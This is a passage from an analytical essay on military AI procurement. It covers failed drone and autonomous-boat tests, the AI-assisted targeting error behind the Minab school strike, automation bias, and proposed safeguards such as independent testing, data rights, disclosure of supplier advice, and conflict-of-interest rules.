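Some tests in the United States have also gone badly. One Altius fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres above an Air Force base in Florida, and another crashed after a spiral descent. According to DroneXL (2025), the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract for the drone on the same day as the crashes. The contract is more reasonable than its timing makes it look, because it covers testing, training and support, and the crashes show that the drone needs more testing.

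More than a dozen autonomous boats failed in a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible deaths. Anduril accepts that a software fault forced crews to tow several boats to shore, and says it corrected the fault before testing resumed. In June a drone boat under tow capsized a support vessel and threw its captain into the water. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the drone had received an inadvertent command.

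In a separate test in July, boats made by the startup Saronic and its rival BlackSea Technologies collided. One had stalled, and the other hit it and leapt over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the capsizing and the collision resulted from human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. Without giving a reason, the Pentagon then paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, an established defence contractor that supplied some of the control software.

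These accidents illustrate a problem with buying from many specialised companies. A boat and its software can each pass their own tests and still fail to work together at sea. Someone has to test the combination, usually the buyer, because no single supplier controls all of it.

Heat caused more basic failures in July 2026, when the Army held a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert at nearly 43°C. Servers overheated, batteries would not recharge, and operators had to land an Anduril drone early. Soldiers used no more than half of their drones' maximum flying time, to save power and avoid losing aircraft. A Wall Street Journal account, summarised in Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, also reports that the AI tools greatly sped up intelligence analysis and target selection. So the software delivered the speed its makers had promised,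 but the account does not report how many of the chosen targets were right.

### "We do fail … a lot"

Anduril responds that failure is part of how it works. More than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and the company argues that journalists have picked out a few bad days. After a Ghost X spun out of control in Germany in January 2025, engineers found the cause and soldiers flew the aircraft successfully later in the same exercise. Thirteen Army units have since flown the Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours.

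This is a good reply to most of the test stories, because a trial that never produces a failure is probably too easy, and a list of accidents means little without the number of attempts. The company's success figures need the same scrutiny, since it says a brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in training but doesn't explain how effectiveness was measured.

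The reply is less convincing for Ukraine, where the people who found the faults were at war. It also depends on someone looking for them. Reuters (2025) reported on an Army memo that rated a battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir "very high risk". Anduril says that early security reviews found weaknesses in the test version and that engineers fixed them within weeks. If so, the process worked as it should, because the Army checked the system before soldiers depended on it. With half as many staff in its main testing office, the Pentagon will find fewer such problems in time.

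Anduril also argues that "an 85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late. Few testers would disagree, but the usual choice is between 85 per cent now and perhaps 95 per cent in six months. Whether to wait also depends on how the remaining 15 per cent fail. The army loses some money and firepower if those drones don't take off, but waiting may be worth it if they would attack the wrong vehicles.

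Established companies fail too. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to equip soldiers with augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what the wearer sees. The Brennan Center found that the partnership never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since reassigned the contract to Anduril. Microsoft had far more money and experience than any startup, so its failure is evidence against the idea that a larger supplier is a safe choice. Whether Anduril will do better is still unknown.

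The startups' strongest advantage may be the speed of their early work. Lefeuvre (2025), in *Military Innovation*, examined four European companies, including Helsing, and concluded that startups build prototypes faster and more adventurously than established firms, but are weaker at production and need large partners. Her evidence mainly concerns business strategy and orders, though, and an order shows only that a government expected the product to work.

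### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 168 in the first days, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), while O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

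Commercial satellite images show much of what went wrong. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017 the site had new walls and separate entrances, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

The rest of the story comes from anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation:

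1. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database.
2. Before the war, planners fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
3. The White House wanted an overwhelming attack, which shortened the time for checking targets. With Maven, staff condensed much of the work of preparing target lists from hours into minutes.
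4. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had chosen not to involve it.

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

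Palantir has a reasonable defence, because the government is mainly responsible for the data it puts into Maven, and the software passed on an error that people had failed to correct for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no available evidence shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Maven also contained Anthropic's Claude at the time, but it is not known what part, if any, Claude played in the targeting.

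Palantir weakened that defence by what it did after the strike. It added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. If Palantir could build this within months, it could probably have built it before the war. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. A buyer that defines risk mainly as delay will order software that produces target lists faster, and the supplier will deliver it.

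Minab is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI protects civilians through precision. Both missiles hit the site planners had chosen, so better guidance would have changed nothing. Choosing the right target depended on a fact that never reached the main database.

United Nations investigators considered the strike more serious than an "error". They found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime, because American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The investigators also wrote that the Americans had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and an official told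 Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians".

A slower process might have made the same mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who had no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and in 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. But the playground was visible in satellite images, and a reviewer with a few minutes to study a recent one would have had a fair chance of noticing it.

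### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. The officials' account of Minab resembles the second error. If a planner believes that Maven flags outdated information, the absence of a flag looks like confirmation that the information is current, even though the software never checked.

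Working under pressure makes this worse, since people have less time to look elsewhere and only a tidy screen to rely on. The planners' psychology is not the only cause, however, because someone with a few minutes and no other source may approve a target without trusting the software at all.

CNN reported in September that, in a later incident, American officials had wrongly concluded from AI-produced intelligence that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The United States had already moved forces to compel an inspection when the mistake was discovered, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*. One source told CNN that the incident had nearly started a war. Speed increased the danger of escalation in this case, a danger that the startups' warnings about China seldom mention.

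### How many errors can reviewers catch?

An invented example shows what human review can and can't do. Suppose that software nominates 1,000 objects as targets with 95 per cent accuracy, so 50 are mistakes. Reviewers never reject a valid target, but they have time to check only 400 objects, chosen at random. They catch four out of five mistakes among those objects if they have independent information, such as fresh photographs, but none if they see only the data that the software used.

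| What happens to the 600 unchecked objects | Reviewers' information | Attacks | Mistaken attacks | Valid targets left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces attack them | Same data as the software | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Forces attack them | Independent | 984 | 34 | 0 |
| Forces wait | Same data as the software | 400 | 20 | 570 |
| Forces wait | Independent | 384 | 4 | 570 |

If forces attack every target that nobody has objected to, the burden of proof falls on the reviewer. Requiring someone to confirm each target first shifts that burden to whoever wants the attack. With independent information, this change reduces the mistakes from 34 to 4, but it also leaves 570 valid targets unattacked.

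The wait matters more for some targets than for others. A mobile missile launcher may fire or disappear within the hour, whereas a building will usually still be there the next day. Planners in February had a reason to strike even buildings without waiting, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. That reason is much stronger for an active headquarters than for a site that nobody had looked at closely in years.

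More reviewers would reduce the conflict between speed and care. Checking 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. Working around the clock, fourteen teams could finish in a day, while the one person left on Central Command's civilian harm team would have needed two weeks.

The 95 per cent figure also depends on who decides which answers are correct. If testers had compared Maven's recommendations with the military's own database, they would have marked the Minab school as a correct target. An accuracy score is useful only if testers check the answers against what is actually on the ground, which is slower and more expensive than checking a database. An accuracy score also gives a mistake that destroys a full classroom the same weight as one that destroys an empty shed.

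### What the Pentagon has not published

To show that AI reduces civilian harm, a supplier or a government would need to compare the share of attacks that are mistaken, and the total number of attacks, with and without AI. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published such figures for Maven. The claim that AI has made American attacks less accurate overall also lacks these figures. Lewis argues that armed forces that don't assess the effects of their operations can't know whether their tools are making things better or worse.

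The Pentagon's report on Minab could answer some narrower questions, such as how long reviewers had, what Maven showed them and how many other targets were based on equally old intelligence. The full investigation began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported calls for the report's release. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

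## How can governments use industry expertise without adopting its view of risk?

A ministry that wants to know how a targeting tool fails usually has to ask the company that sells it. The company's engineers trained the model, saw its early mistakes and know which ones they have fixed. But they also hope for a contract, and their investors may want to see one before the next funding round. Most reformers therefore want governments to listen to the engineers on how the tool works, but to decide for themselves which harms matter, how much harm is acceptable and who must prove what.

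Officials make many decisions about the risks of military AI while they are buying it. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, by Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin (February 2026), draws on policy documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states that have promised to use military AI responsibly apply those promises when they speed up purchases. They want officials to question whether they need AI, to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and to know who is responsible for each decision.

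### Questioning the need

Before looking at products, officials can write down the military problem and compare AI with other ways of solving it. This lets the state decide which harm it is trying to prevent. A supplier's demonstration starts from the problem its product solves, so officials who begin there may never consider alternatives such as hiring more analysts. SIPRI thinks closer contact with suppliers could help officials ask better questions, but warns that it could also let industry shape what the military says it needs.

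Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, adopted in 2024, brings in experts at the start of a programme to challenge its assumptions, though it doesn't explicitly mention responsible AI. Ukraine relies more on its soldiers, whose units choose from more than 1,000 products on an online marketplace called Brave1 and buy directly. The units know their needs better than a ministry does, but they can choose only from what companies have already built.

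Questioning the need is probably the least demanding safeguard, since it takes only some staff time and enough technical knowledge to compare the options. But officials can easily skip it when a minister has already ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first".

### Setting the limits before the offers arrive

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, the records a company must keep and how testers will check the product. A ministry that does this before it sees any offers decides for itself what level of harm is acceptable. If it waits, the error rate of the best available product can easily become the standard.

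Suppliers would benefit too, because they could design for the requirements from the start instead of making expensive changes later. Microsoft's headset for soldiers shows what can happen when requirements are vague. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, auditors found in 2022 that Pentagon officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing it. In 2023, a congressman said that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment. The programme had cost around $1.5 billion by then.

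Companies are a poor source of legal limits on military AI. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) examine the idea that engineers can make such systems "lawful by design". They find that the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and BAE Systems hardly mention the laws of war. The companies may still employ specialists in those laws, but a ministry shouldn't assume that they do.

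A company cannot guarantee that its product will be used lawfully, because that depends on where and how soldiers use it. Software that recognises tanks well in an empty desert may be unreliable in a crowded town. The laws of war also primarily bind states rather than their suppliers. A 1977 treaty requires its members to review whether new weapons and methods of warfare would break international law, but it is unclear whether this covers software that only recommends targets. A ministry can make reviews of such software compulsory in its own rules.

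Ministries can weaken rules that they wrote themselves, so the Brennan Center wants Congress to put more of them into law. In March 2026 it proposed a law based on the safeguards in Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, with fewer loopholes. Donald Trump cancelled the memorandum three months later, but he could not have cancelled a law so easily. The center also wants Congress to specify what human judgement over autonomous weapons requires, ban systems that can't meet that standard, and allow emergency exceptions only in genuine emergencies and with an end date. A bill from Senator Peter Welch would require the Pentagon to submit risk assessments every year.

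Laws change slowly, which is a drawback with a technology that improves every few months. So Congress could write the principle and the burden of proof into law and let the Pentagon update the technical standards.

### Testing what suppliers claim

Independent testing returns the burden of proof to the supplier. The Pentagon's responsible AI worksheets failed to do this because officials couldn't check the answers.

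According to a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by the Brennan Center, target-recognition software developed under the Pentagon's Project Maven correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions, but only 30 per cent in falling snow. Soldiers managed 84 per cent. Newer models may do much better, but a ministry can find out only by testing them. In 2021 an Air Force system correctly detected missile threats just 25 per cent of the time, because the test footage was shot from a different angle than the footage in its training data. A supplier that tested such a system on its own footage could honestly report a high score.

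In November 2025 Britain's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot, the AI Model Arena, to make models easier to compare. Built with a British company, Advai, it measures them against the Ministry of Defence's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A company that runs tests for a ministry is also a supplier, but the ministry can at least require that it doesn't sell the products it tests. The Pentagon did not keep testing and selling separate when it turned to Scale AI for help testing language models.

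The Brennan Center wants the Pentagon to expand its main test office, which Pete Hegseth cut in half, and to keep publishing the office's annual unclassified reports. But SIPRI notes that tests show only part of how machine-learning systems behave, because testers can't try every situation and engineers often can't explain a particular error.

### Rights to data and source code

A ministry can't keep checking a product after delivery unless the contract gives it access to the information it needs. The Brennan Center recommends that the Pentagon negotiate enough data rights to audit commercial systems and monitor their risks. It cites the F-35 fighter, whose maintenance the Pentagon left to Lockheed Martin early in the programme. Officials have since struggled to oversee repairs and control costs.

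Governments and suppliers disagree most about access to source code, but operational records may be more useful for safety. A model's code reveals little about why the model mistakes a bus for an army truck. Records of what the software recommended, what the operator did and what was really there show how often such mistakes happen. Suppliers also have less reason to refuse access to these records, because the army's own operations produce them. For the code, the two sides can use escrow, in which a neutral party holds a copy and releases it to the government if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops providing the service.

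Neither arrangement helps if the product depends on a network that someone else controls. Gupta (2026) recalls in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in Crimea and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there, and Ukraine couldn't compel him to. Full rights to the drones' software would not have restored the connection. Ukraine needed a second network, which costs far more than adding a clause to a contract.

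### Who advises, and on what

SIPRI's report on industry engagement and regulatory capture recommends formal channels for companies' advice and criteria for choosing which companies take part in policy discussions. A ministry could invite engineers to explain how a product fails, then ask a wider group how much failure is acceptable. The officials who consulted Palantir and five other council members in Britain's review of software buying could have put the same question to weapons testers and specialists in civilian harm, who would probably have been quicker to notice if a proposal removed a useful check.

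If governments published the advice they receive from suppliers, outsiders could see whether officials had simply accepted it. The UK Parliament publishes transcripts when suppliers give evidence to its committees, as founders of two small companies, Flyby Technology and 2iC, have done, so rivals and critics can read and answer their claims. Outsiders could not do this with the recommendations of Palantir's group until journalists obtained them. Some advisers publish their own views. Air Street Capital's *Britain’s Defence Strategy* (2025) describes the venture capital firm's submission to the government's defence review, in which it urged ministers to waste no time. But voluntary publication may not reveal the advice of the companies with most to hide.

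A rule could require ministries to publish all written policy advice from companies within a month, after removing trade secrets. It would also have to cover meetings and calls, because companies might otherwise make their requests by phone. The rule would cost little, though some engineers would be less candid about their products' faults. Ministries could protect that candour by keeping technical reports confidential while still publishing any request to change a rule.

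Conflict-of-interest rules apply to the people who make decisions. The Brennan Center lists eight senior appointees in Trump's second administration who came from defence technology companies or investment firms. One is Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former partner at the venture firm Shield Capital. Recusal agreements generally don't keep such officials out of broad policy decisions. A stricter rule would let these officials explain the technology but not decide how much proof it needs.

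Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they join a supplier. A one-year wait would have delayed Barney Kistruck's move from Britain's Ministry of Defence to Palantir. But people with valuable skills may refuse government work if it limits where they can work next, so the wait should probably be longest for officials who wrote purchasing rules or awarded contracts. The Brennan Center also wants rules to stop major donors from using money to sway defence decisions that affect their own finances.

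### Paying for other experts

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which left members more dependent on industry for technical advice. The Brennan Center proposes a new science and technology hub with its own experts. It also recommends a commission, including civil society groups, to study whether the military should have its own AI models, separate from commercial ones.

Public money can reduce experts' dependence on suppliers, but it may make the experts dependent on the ministries that pay them. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded the procurement report by Goussac and Boulanin. The report asks defence ministries to do much more work, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened its recommendations. A ministry that paid several institutes through an independent body would have less power over any one of them.

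Funding could also bring in people who speak for foreign civilians, since the harm they suffer is easily forgotten when only buyers and sellers are present. Some would reject the whole purchase. In *When algorithms go to war*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the campaign group Privacy International call for a moratorium on using AI systems to apply force, and want companies to check whether their products contribute to human rights violations. Officials wouldn't have to agree, but they would have to explain why they considered some risk to civilians acceptable.

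Governments could go further and regulate the investors who press startups to move quickly. In *Beware the Hype*, a policy brief addressed partly to Britain's Ministry of Defence, Schwarz warns that venture capital may seriously harm ethical safeguards and peace unless governments regulate it appropriately. She objects to a "move fast and break things" ethos in organisations that make life-and-death decisions. According to Common Dreams, Michael Brenes and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute have also urged Congress to regulate venture capital in military AI.

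Limiting investment would address a cause of the urgency, but it would affect careful companies as well as reckless ones. Ministries can already act more directly by refusing products that haven't passed their tests. If they did so consistently, investors would have a financial reason to pay for better testing.

### What the safeguards cost

Extra rules can favour large companies. If the paperwork and tests for a contract cost $500,000 regardless of its size, they take up 10 per cent of a $5 million contract but only 0.1 per cent of a $500 million one. A prime contractor already employs people to do this work, while a startup may have to take engineers off product development.

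Babcock's *Unlocking SME Potential In Defence* (2026) recommends matching contract requirements to a small company's scale without lowering standards. Babcock is itself a large British contractor, and its plan would keep prime contractors closely involved by having them invest in smaller firms. The basic idea is still sensible if officials match the paperwork to the size of the company and the testing to the danger of the product, since a five-person startup's targeting tool can kill as many people as a prime contractor's. The ministry could pay for the tests, which would move the cost to taxpayers but let small companies compete.

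Safeguards can also delay urgent equipment. *Private capital in UK defence* (Terhorst, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, advises the government to accept more risk in faster procurement, partly to attract investors. Official figures may understate some delays. RUSI notes that when the government assesses investments in defence companies, it counts only the days its own staff spend on the assessment. The count can stop while officials wait for a company to answer questions, even though the company and its investors are still waiting for a decision.

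Testing during development is the best way to reduce delay. If a product takes twelve months to build and six months to test, doing one after the other takes eighteen months. If testers start on early versions in the seventh month and need only one more month with the finished product, the army gets it after thirteen. This costs more, because testers spend time on versions that engineers later discard. The testers also have to stay independent while working beside the engineers every week. Some trials still have to wait for the final version, especially those that check whether it works with other equipment.

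Even Ukraine reportedly requires a legal and ethical review before a product can receive funding or go on sale through Brave1, though few details of the review are public. But its government has said it doesn't plan to regulate AI in defence, because it wants to innovate quickly.

Secrecy is harder to overcome because an enemy who learned that a tool fails in snow could wait for snow before attacking. The Brennan Center suggests that the Pentagon publish unclassified summaries of how it uses AI, whether it has tested each system adequately and what role contractors play. Afina (2023), in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, finds some opacity in defence understandable but argues that slow deliberation is part of democratic control. A ministry could announce that a tool had passed an independent test and show the detailed results only to a parliamentary committee with security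 clearance. The public would have to trust the committee, but that is better than having to trust the supplier.

Governments also can't match what AI companies pay, but they need fewer engineers to test a product than a company needs to build it, and they can hire outside testers for specialised work. Allies could also share test results. SIPRI (2026) wants states to discuss procurement internationally because many are now working on the same problems alone. Shared tests would still need local additions, since a tool that works in Norway may fail in Kenya.

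### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an army wants to find enemy artillery faster. A gun typically moves 12 minutes after a drone films it, but the army takes 40 minutes to locate it: 25 to transfer the footage and 15 for analysts to search it. A startup offers software that cuts the search to five minutes.

The software alone would reduce the total to 30 minutes, which is still too slow. A better data link alone would cut the transfer to five minutes and the total to 20. The army needs both to get down to ten minutes. If officials had started from the startup's demonstration, they might have bought only the software, and the army would still have found the gun too late.

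The next table follows the purchase through the six stages that SIPRI uses to describe military procurement.

| Stage | What the ministry does | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Compares the software with a better data link and more analysts | Officials question whether they need AI |
| Requirements | Publishes a limit of one civilian vehicle per 100 recommended targets, after hearing from lawyers and independent experts | The state sets the acceptable level of harm |
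| Search for suppliers | Sends every company the same written questions and publishes their policy advice | Formal channels and disclosure |
| Selection | Tests each product on footage that no supplier has seen, while an official who used to work for one bidder steps aside | Independent testing and conflict-of-interest rules |
| Contract and delivery | Secures access to records, notice of every update and the right to keep an older version | Data rights |
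| Review | Counts both late reports and mistaken recommendations, and names an official who can suspend the software | Clear responsibility |

In the tests, the startup's software wrongly recommends 2 civilian vehicles per 1,000 targets in clear weather and 40 per 1,000 in snow. The clear-weather rate is well below the limit, but the snow rate is far above it. The ministry approves it for clear weather only, so soldiers can start using it while the engineers work on the fault. A commander who wants to use it in snow during an emergency needs a waiver, which expires after 30 days and requires a second analyst to check each target.

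Four months later the startup sends an update. Testers run it overnight on the original footage and on some new scenes, added so that the company can't just prepare for the old test. Mistakes in snow have fallen to 6 per 1,000, but those in clear weather have risen to 15 because the new version confuses some tractors with guns. The army has the right to keep older versions, so it uses the old one in clear weather and the new one in snow. Without that right, it might have received the update automatically and discovered the problem with tractors only after a mistaken strike.
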